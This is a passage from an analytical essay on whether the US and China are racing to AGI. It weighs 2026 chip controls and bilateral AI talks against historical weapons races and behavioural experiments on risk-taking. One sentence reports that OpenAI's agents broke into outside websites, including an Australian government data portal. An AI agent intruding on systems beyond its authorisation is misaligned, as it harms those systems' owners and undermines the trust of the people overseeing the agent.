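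The evidence for a Chinese state race to AGI is much weaker. Even the American side has been divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He and David Sacks wanted to win by getting the world to use American technology. That is competition for customers, and it carries little of the danger in the models.

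The best argument that the United States and China are not racing to AGI is therefore that China has neither set AGI as a target nor built a project to reach it. Those who think there is a race can best argue that China has the companies, the money and the motive, and would keep any serious attempt secret. The public evidence favors the first argument, but it describes China's present policy, which Beijing could change quickly if it came to believe what Washington was saying.

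### The test of the chip controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of the spiral model in AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer reports that officials acted partly because they feared that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. If so, belief in a race had produced a hostile act the month before ChatGPT was released.

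President Trump later let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one step below its best. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats such loosening as a sign that the American government was not consistently racing either. But on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* (2026).

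China has responded much as the spiral model predicts. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and its foreign ministry called the rule a classic case of economic coercion. A CNN report of November 2026 adds that Chinese exports of rare earths to the United States were still about 75% below their level before China restricted them, despite a trade deal the year before. (Rare earths are metals that high-technology industries need, and China controls most of the supply. The restrictions were also a reply to American tariffs.)

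Orders for the H200 chip offer limited evidence of how China reacts when the United States relaxes export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. Someone who believes in spirals would say that China had learned from earlier restrictions not to depend on American suppliers and that one concession could not change this, while someone who believes in deterrence would say that China wanted independence all along. China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy.

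The controls have also made it harder to work together on safety, according to American experts whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite. The two writers add that the international network of safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

There is much less evidence for the last step of the loop, in which fear makes China more willing to risk a disaster. China has responded to the controls by spending on chips and restricting minerals, but it has not visibly cut safety. One anecdote that bears on this step comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai just as the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for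 people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Better evidence that belief in a race lowers caution comes from the United States, where the defence department has told its officials to put speed first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led the country to sacrifice domestic regulation. Race talk may therefore have increased acceptance of risk more in the United States than in China.

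### The AI dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and the two governments began a new series of talks in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that they had held the first as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to continue the talks.

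Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the two governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round of dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

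An incident channel could help break a spiral, because one side's accident can look like an attack to the other. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026) quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who asks how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate. The channel would give them a way to begin doing so. The September announcements did not settle what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

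Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should be left to AI alone.

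The agreement would address one route to a shared disaster, a war that neither government had ordered. But no written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that at the end of November neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

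American officials did not treat the talks as a reason to stop racing. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Timothy Frudd (2026) reports in The Epoch Times that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and then repeated that whoever wins will win. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump felt able to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If Chan is right, the talks happened more because of a comfortable lead than because hostility had eased, and they might not survive a Chinese breakthrough.

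### Hostility that is older than AI

A sceptic can reply that the United States and China have reasons to distrust each other that are unrelated to AI. Their armies fought in Korea in the 1950s, and they have faced several crises over Taiwan since. The United States publicly justified the 2022 chip controls mainly by the military uses of chips, and it might have imposed them even if nobody in Washington had mentioned AGI. The Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November 2026 also want tighter controls. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who want to race usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did.

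*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concedes that tensions already exist and claims only that an AI race would make them worse. For example, much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) likewise warns that the winner-takes-all view in Washington could increase the risk of conflict over Taiwan.

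Old hostility and a spiral can exist together, and a formula in the style of Richardson's arms equations shows how. Suppose each state's enmity consists of a baseline g, from disputes that have nothing to do with AI, plus a fraction a of its rival's enmity. If the two states are alike, enmity settles at

e = g / (1 − a)

With g = 0.3 and a = 0.5, e is 0.6, and half of it comes from the spiral. If the two governments reacted less strongly to each other, so that a was 0.2, e would fall to about 0.38. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals can keep a mutual pause only if e is below about 0.39. A calmer relationship could therefore make a pause possible without settling any of the old disputes. But the sceptic would be right if the baseline were 0.5, because enmity would then be too high for a pause even without the spiral.

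The baseline also depends on what people believe about AI. A Chinese leader who is ready to fight over Taiwan may not much mind if an American company builds the best AI model, as long as he doesn't think the model will determine who gets Taiwan. Once he believes that the winner of the AI race will be able to dictate terms to everyone else, every older dispute gives him a reason not to lose the race.

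## What past weapons races show

Long before AI, American and Soviet leaders had to choose between speed and shared safety when developing atomic, hydrogen and biological weapons. Records of their decisions can show how much risk they thought they were taking, whether they took it because they feared their rival, and what they did when that fear grew or faded.

### The first atomic test

Two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy if they collide hard enough. Physicists worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to start such reactions, which would heat the surrounding air in turn until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, described the scare to Horgan (2015) in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. After Edward Teller raised the idea in 1942, Robert Oppenheimer went to tell Arthur Compton, his superior. Meanwhile,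 Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller soon accepted this, and that Oppenheimer did too when he got back.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up a fuller calculation in 1946, a year after the test. They exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain, and still found that hot air would lose energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. At extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but the three men noted, in a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that reaching such temperatures would take far larger bombs than anyone was then considering. They nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

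The best-known figure for the risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with Compton in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan reports the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and there was no probability to quote, because ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus adds that many of Compton's remarks in the interview match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Buck may have copied some of them.

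Stafford and colleagues' description of physicists who stayed worried until the test fits some of them at most. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought of the danger that morning because he was worrying that a part he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would burn. But Compton, in Bethe's view, never saw the calculations and never stopped worrying. James Conant, a senior administrator on the project, wrote that when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

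Even if the project's leaders did accept a risk of three in a million, slight hostility to Germany would have been enough to make them do so. Under the simple rule p < q × e, where p is the risk and e is hostility to the rival, a state will take that risk with q = 0.5 if e is above six in a million.

The organisers took the danger to people nearby more seriously. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, cites the papers of the officer who commanded an evacuation detachment.

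In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around then, after hearing that the Germans had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work went on at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States was still fighting Japan, and Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. The test took place the day before the conference opened.

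The Americans did not become more cautious once Germany, the rival they had feared, was defeated. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fear of a particular rival drives risk-taking, because another rival was already taking Germany's place and most of the physicists believed by then that no shared danger remained.

Germany is also a poor example of restraint. Nautilus reports that it never pursued the bomb seriously because its scientists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, did recall that Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the idea that the earth he ruled might become a glowing star.

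### The hydrogen bomb

American physicists had discussed a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", since 1942, but treated it as a distant project. In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. A small group, including Teller, the atomic energy commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon, then pushed for a crash programme (Wellerstein 2026, *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*). Truman approved work on the bomb about four months after the detection. This is the clearest case here of greater fear of a rival coming before a decision to go faster.

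The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to ask other countries to make the same promise, and they thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

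The scientists who advised the United States against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 argued that coming second would do the country little harm, because it could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. None of them assumed that the Soviet Union was harmless. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. Their plan treats the decision as a trust game, in which each side is willing to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

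Some officials believed the shared danger was large. The six members in the majority were "alarmed as to the possible global effects of the radioactivity" from even a few bombs. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent Truman a memorandum in which the commission warned that perhaps ten such bombs might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. The commissioners said they hoped for a tentative answer soon (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*).

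Fears that ten hydrogen bombs could make the planet uninhabitable were probably too pessimistic. Wellerstein says many analyses at the time assumed a bomb of about 40 megatons, so ten would have totaled about 400 megatons. Countries set off roughly that much in atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1980. The fallout reached the whole planet and probably caused many thousands of cancers, but the planet remained habitable. Ten bombs dropped on cities in one war would have been far worse for the people in those cities.

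The US Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. Gordon Dean, who was in the minority, favored building it if talks with Moscow failed, and thought that renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and said that American restraint "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to refrain from building the weapon.

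If a Soviet bomb was coming whatever the United States did, the Joint Chiefs did not need to show that the radioactivity was harmless.

Waiting could also have made sense on purely military grounds. The designs of the time needed tritium, and the reactors that made it could otherwise have made plutonium. According to Wellerstein, each gram of tritium meant 70 to 80 grams less plutonium. If a hydrogen bomb needed a kilogram of tritium, building one would have meant about 30 fewer atomic bombs, when the whole United States stockpile was about 169. Henry Smyth, another commissioner, also pointed out that holding back was easier to reverse than going ahead at full speed.

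On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the commission by letter to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). He sounded more committed in public, saying in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He also ordered a review of American strategy in light of Soviet nuclear progress, and the review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. In March, after the British had arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to Moscow, Truman told officials to prepare for production.

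Truman also faced pressure at home to build the hydrogen bomb. The secret debate had leaked in November, McMahon's congressional committee wanted the bomb, and polls the following spring found that nearly 80% of Americans did too. Wellerstein says that Truman had personal reservations. Nobody can say how he would have decided if Congress had opposed the bomb and the Soviet threat had been the same.

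American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. Andrei Sakharov, who had joined it in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness. He could not be certain of this, but he knew the programme and the men who ran it.

The worst accident of the hydrogen bomb race came during a test in March 1954, when an American device called Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6, because they assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers did not know about this risk, so they had not chosen to accept it to get ahead of the Soviet Union.

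### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop offensive biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies, but his advisers thought the United States had little use for such weapons when it could retaliate with nuclear ones. They also feared that American research would help poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons, with no provision for routine inspections.

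The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better.

If Alibek is right, the Soviet Union went on racing against a rival that had stopped. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, but they would also have exposed the Soviet programme. Soviet leaders might have wanted the weapons even if they had believed that Nixon had ended the American programme, because a secret arsenal gives a country an advantage over a rival that has given up its own. Alibek's memoir is better evidence of what the scientists thought than of what the leaders wanted.

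In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took the hospital records. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. According to Alibek, who heard the story from others, workers had removed a clogged filter and had not logged the removal, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter.

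The government moved its production of anthrax weapons to Kazakhstan and went on developing stronger strains. It had learned how deadly an accident could be but was still unwilling to give up the programme. Secrecy also made the accident worse, because doctors treated patients without knowing what had infected them.

Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the release was mainly a danger to Soviet citizens. The programme also worked on smallpox, which spreads easily. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak in the port of Aralsk killed three people. It may have begun with a weapon test on an island in the Aral Sea, though experts disagree. If the disease had spread beyond the quarantine, it could have reached the Soviet Union's enemies as well.

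In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk deaths and ordered an end to the biological weapons programme. By then the Cold War was over, defectors had exposed the programme, and the Soviet Union, which had funded it, had dissolved. Any of these could explain his decision, and Western governments have doubted that the Russian military fully obeyed the order.

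### Keeping nuclear weapons ready

A state with nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever its leader orders their use and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Most measures that help achieve one goal make the other harder to achieve.

Eisenhower favoured readiness when he let American commanders use nuclear weapons without reaching him first. He kept the arrangement secret. Stafford and colleagues infer that he wanted to improve the chances of winning a war, since a secret arrangement could not have deterred the Soviet Union from starting one. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a Soviet attack might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy did not cancel the arrangement, and it continued in some form under President Johnson.

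In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered code locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Relations with the Soviet Union were close to their worst, between the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. But the officials who wanted the locks were thinking at least as much about allies as about the Soviet Union. Members of Congress who visited bases in Europe had found American bombs on German aircraft, guarded by a single American sentry. In December 1962, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them.

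States also weigh the risk of accidents against vulnerability to a rival when they set alert levels. During the 1960s the US Air Force kept bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One bomber broke up over North Carolina in January 1961, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of its bombs from exploding. An explosion would have become a shared disaster only if Washington had mistaken it for an attack and retaliated. The United States ended the flights after two more crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. By then it also had missiles in silos and on submarines that could survive a first strike, so ending the flights reduced its security much less than it would have in 1961.

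Alert levels dropped again when hostility eased. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took bombers and many missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps about a week later. This is some of the best evidence that easing hostility makes states more careful. However, Bush was also worried by a failed coup in Moscow the month before, which had raised the question of who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Even after the Cold War, the United States and Russia each kept hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes.

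### Brinkmanship

In brinkmanship, a state deliberately raises the risk of a shared disaster to frighten its rival into giving way. In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and explained why it can work when an ordinary nuclear threat does not. Nobody believes a leader who promises to destroy both countries over a minor dispute, but a leader can plausibly take a step that might get out of control, such as sending ships to confront the enemy's.

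Enmity works in a similar way here if e stands for how bad it is to back down, compared with the disaster. Suppose a state can either give in or take one more step that has a probability p of causing the disaster. If the disaster doesn't happen, the rival gives in with probability y, and otherwise the state gives in itself. The step is worth taking when

p < y × e / (1 − (1 − y) × e)

If the rival has an even chance of giving in, a state with e = 0.2 will take a risk of up to 11%, and a state with e = 0.8 up to 67%. The political scientist Robert Powell developed much fuller models, in which each side must also guess how much risk the other will run. He found that the more determined side does not always win, because it may wrongly think its rival is even more determined.

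A state that cuts corners in a technology race would remove the danger if it could do so without slowing down, but a state engaged in brinkmanship needs the danger, and needs its rival to notice it, because otherwise the rival has no reason to give way. In October 1969 Nixon put nuclear forces on a higher alert, hoping to persuade Moscow to put pressure on North Vietnam. He hid the alert from the American public but made sure that Soviet intelligence could see it. Eisenhower's delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons can't have been brinkmanship, because he hid it from the Soviet Union as well as the American public.

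In a 2015 article, Powell studied a state that decides how much military force to bring into a crisis. More force makes the state more likely to win a limited fight, but also makes the fight more likely to escalate. This resembles the safety-performance trade-off. A leader may accept the extra risk because it is useful as a threat, because it comes with more force, or for both reasons.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 involved both deliberate risks and unknown ones. Kennedy's naval blockade was a visible step that might have led to war, and he meant it to put pressure on Khrushchev. He couldn't use other dangers this way because he didn't know about them. Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, and the submarines that the US Navy was forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes.

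A race for a new technology gives a state fewer opportunities for brinkmanship, since the rival may not see the danger or believe in it. But a government could advertise how recklessly it was developing AI to make its rival negotiate. The rival could not easily tell this display from real corner-cutting, and might speed up in response.

### When enemies reduced the danger

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Khrushchev announced his decision to withdraw the missiles on the radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline, which opened that August. American and Soviet leaders first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Middle East war, to avoid misreading each other's moves. The hotline did not require the two governments to trust each other or give up any weapons.

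In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An earlier informal pause had lasted from 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during the crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed too, and in 1962 the two countries carried out more nuclear tests than in any other year.

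Disagreement over verification had delayed a test ban treaty for years. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake from abroad, so the Americans asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered two or three. The negotiators solved the problem by excluding underground tests from the treaty. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory, much as Fermi and Rabi had expected in 1949.

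The Cuban missile crisis may have changed both how much leaders feared nuclear war and how hostile they were toward their rivals. It gave them a much clearer idea of what a nuclear war would mean, and in June 1963 Kennedy made a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised. The timing fits the view that the prospect of a shared disaster can restrain enemies, but it does not show whether fear of war or better relations mattered more.

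Washington and Moscow had other reasons to sign. Fallout was already harming both populations, so each government gained something at home whether or not the treaty made war less likely. Both also hoped to make it harder for China to build a bomb, although China refused to sign and tested one in 1964. And the treaty did little to limit their own competition, because it allowed underground tests. The United States conducted more of these after 1963 than it had conducted tests of all kinds before.

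For these reasons the treaty is better evidence about fallout than about the arms race. It shows that bitter enemies can give up a dangerous practice when they can see each other complying and have another way to get most of what they want. A state that stopped work on AI before its rival might have no such alternative.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Only a handful of past weapons races are available to study, and they are famous because a state went ahead with the weapon. Weapons that governments abandoned get much less attention. In the early 1960s, American engineers tested engines for Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radiation along its route, including over allied countries. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1964, partly because ordinary missiles could do the job and partly because the Soviet Union might have copied it. States would look more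 careful if a list of past races included more projects like this.

The cases also all come from a world that survived, since nobody would have been left to record a disaster that killed everyone. If governments had taken five independent decisions, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe every time would have been 59%. At a 30% risk each time, it would have been 17%, which is low but not implausible. We therefore cannot tell from survival alone whether leaders were running a 10% risk or a 30% risk.

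Hostility seldom changed without other conditions changing too, so its effect is hard to isolate. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 coincided with a fierce domestic argument in the United States, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed both the Cuban missile crisis and a change of tone, and the end of the Cold War brought political collapse in Moscow. A better comparison would be between two governments that faced the same weapon with different levels of enmity, but there is no good historical example.

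Britain feared the Soviet Union, but it was hurrying to test a hydrogen bomb in 1957 because a ban on testing was possible and because it wanted to impress the United States, its closest ally, enough to share nuclear secrets again. To make enough material, managers at the Windscale reactors used fuel cartridges with thinner safety margins. One reactor caught fire that October and spread radioactivity over England and parts of Europe.

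Past decisions show that rivalry made people accept a risk only if those people knew about the risk. The designers of the Castle Bravo test did not know that the bomb would be far more powerful than they had predicted. Kennedy knew only part of the risk he took in the Cuban missile crisis, because he did not know that Soviet tactical nuclear weapons were already on the island. The one famous figure for the risk that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere became public 14 years after the test, and Hans Bethe, the physicist who had done the first calculation, called it nonsense.

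Secret documents are useful evidence, but officials and advisers wrote them to win arguments. The Joint Chiefs had a strong incentive to stress the Soviet threat in a memorandum requesting a weapon, and Oppenheimer's committee had a similar incentive to play it down. Some of the evidence also took decades to come out. In November 2026, Wellerstein published what he describes as the first complete text of the committee's 1949 report, with the censored passages restored.

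## What experiments and surveys show

In past weapons races, several conditions usually changed at once, but an experimenter can change one and hold the rest constant. A good test of enmity would offer players the same gamble against friendly and hostile opponents, with the risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. Researchers have mostly studied enmity and shared risk separately, using races between strangers and rivalries in which nobody can cause a disaster.

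### A race between strangers

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a direct test of corner-cutting. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran a company racing one anonymous competitor.

In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

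Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it but did not reduce their opponents' earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

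The table compares what each player could expect from an average race with what players chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | How often players chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

At 10%, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones, so players had little reason to be careful. At 60% and 90%, two reckless players did much worse. If players could only choose to be always Safe or always Unsafe, the 60% and 90% versions would be trust games.

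Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group later. Its players chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often, but 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for players' backgrounds.

The opponent's last move seemed to matter more. In Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise switch half the time, this raises the chance to about 66%. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the chance rises to only about 57%, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). The planned analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless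 than others throughout, so part of the apparent copying may come from reckless players having been paired together.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis includes each player's first move, and not significant if it doesn't. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of position is also hard to separate from a player's character, because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead. The result is consistent with the model in which a capable player who is behind takes risks, but gives it little support.

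Before the race, players chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Their choices did not predict how they raced.

The experiment did not vary hostility, and every player had a competitor, so the results can't show whether rivalry made people take more risk than they would have taken alone. Measured in money, enmity (e) was high for everyone because the prize was much larger than the earnings from the rounds. Losing cost a player almost as much as a setback would have, which puts e above 0.8 in a race of average length.

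### The game behind the experiment

The design comes from a race game that Han and colleagues published in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) restates the game and tests it on networks of competitors. In this evolutionary model, players tend to copy others who have done well instead of working out the best strategy.

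Suppose the final prize is worth far more than anything the players earn on the way. Unsafe players advance s times as fast as safe ones, and lose everything with probability p. Two unsafe players share the prize sooner but may lose it, so they do worse than two safe players when

p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, however, which helps unsafe play to spread. If players meet both kinds equally often, the safe ones earn more only when

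p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, as in the experiment, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe play takes over. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that unsafe play spreads less when a few players compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Such a pattern can't help much in a race between two states.

A disaster in this game takes away only the gains of those who took the risk, so a reckless rival's accident does not harm a careful player. In the experiment, losing could even be an advantage. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare is to start Safe and then copy the opponent. Against someone who always chooses Unsafe, this keeps the player half a step behind and out of danger.

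Unlike the experiment's participants, a state cannot escape a shared disaster, which gives it an extra reason to deploy before a careless rival does. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main reasons a state might race, along with the fear of harming everyone.

### Whether people want to hurt a rival group

Enmity can mean fear of what a rival will do or a wish to see it worse off. Psychologists have tried to measure that wish in games between groups. In an older game, players could pay to help their own group only in a way that also hurt the other group, so nobody could tell which effect they wanted. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, added a second option that cost the same and helped just as much but didn't affect the other group. Contributions to the harmful option fell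 from about 30% to about 6%.

These groups had no history. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, repeated the game with 395 German football fans, this time varying the hostility between groups. Fans played in groups of three from the same club against fans of their own club, a club with no special rivalry, or a bitter rival, such as Schalke for Dortmund. Each fan had €40 to keep or contribute, but only six participants, drawn at random, received real money.

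About 23% of fans chose to harm the other group when they could have helped their own without doing so. This share was far higher than in the artificial groups, but it was no higher when the other group supported a bitter rival than when it supported the same club.

Weisel and Böhm also ran a version in which the extra option helped the other group, again at no extra cost. Enmity had a large effect in this version. Overall, 35% of fans withheld the help, but 60% did when the other group was a bitter rival.

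A second study, with 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties, found the same pattern with one exception. When the other group supported the NPD, a far-right party that most of the students considered immoral, about half of contributors chose the harmful option. When contributors could help NPD supporters for free, 85% refused.

Field experiments in Northern Ireland also link hostility to refusing help. *Cooperation and conflict* reports that people who felt least threatened by the other community had a 64% chance of donating to one of its schools, compared with 20% for those who felt most threatened. The study did not manipulate how threatened people felt, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Feeling threatened was not clearly linked to how much people gave to their own community's schools.

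If citizens and officials react as these players did, hostility would increase their refusal to share something useful, such as a method for keeping AI under control, more than their willingness to sabotage a rival. The NPD result suggests that moral condemnation may be more dangerous than ordinary rivalry, and American supporters of racing often describe the Chinese government in moral terms. But none of these players risked a disaster by choosing harm. The games measure how people value a rival's loss, but not how much danger to themselves they would accept to cause it.

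### When a strike ruins both players

Fear can make people attack a stranger they have no wish to hurt. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), either of two players could strike the other in any round, destroying the other's earnings and ability to strike back, but the attacker gained no money. Abbink and de Haan found that players did not strike out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that the other player would, and in some conditions up to 80% of players struck. Mutual trust reduced this considerably.

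In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 Australian students for 13 rounds of an arms race that could end in disaster for both sides. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player could buy a rocket for A$1, and in any round a player could strike for A$1.50. The player with more rockets would ruin the other and stay safe. If the two had equal numbers, a strike by either would ruin both.

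| Conditions | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 21 of 30 |
| The same head start, and the players can trade | 7 of 26 |

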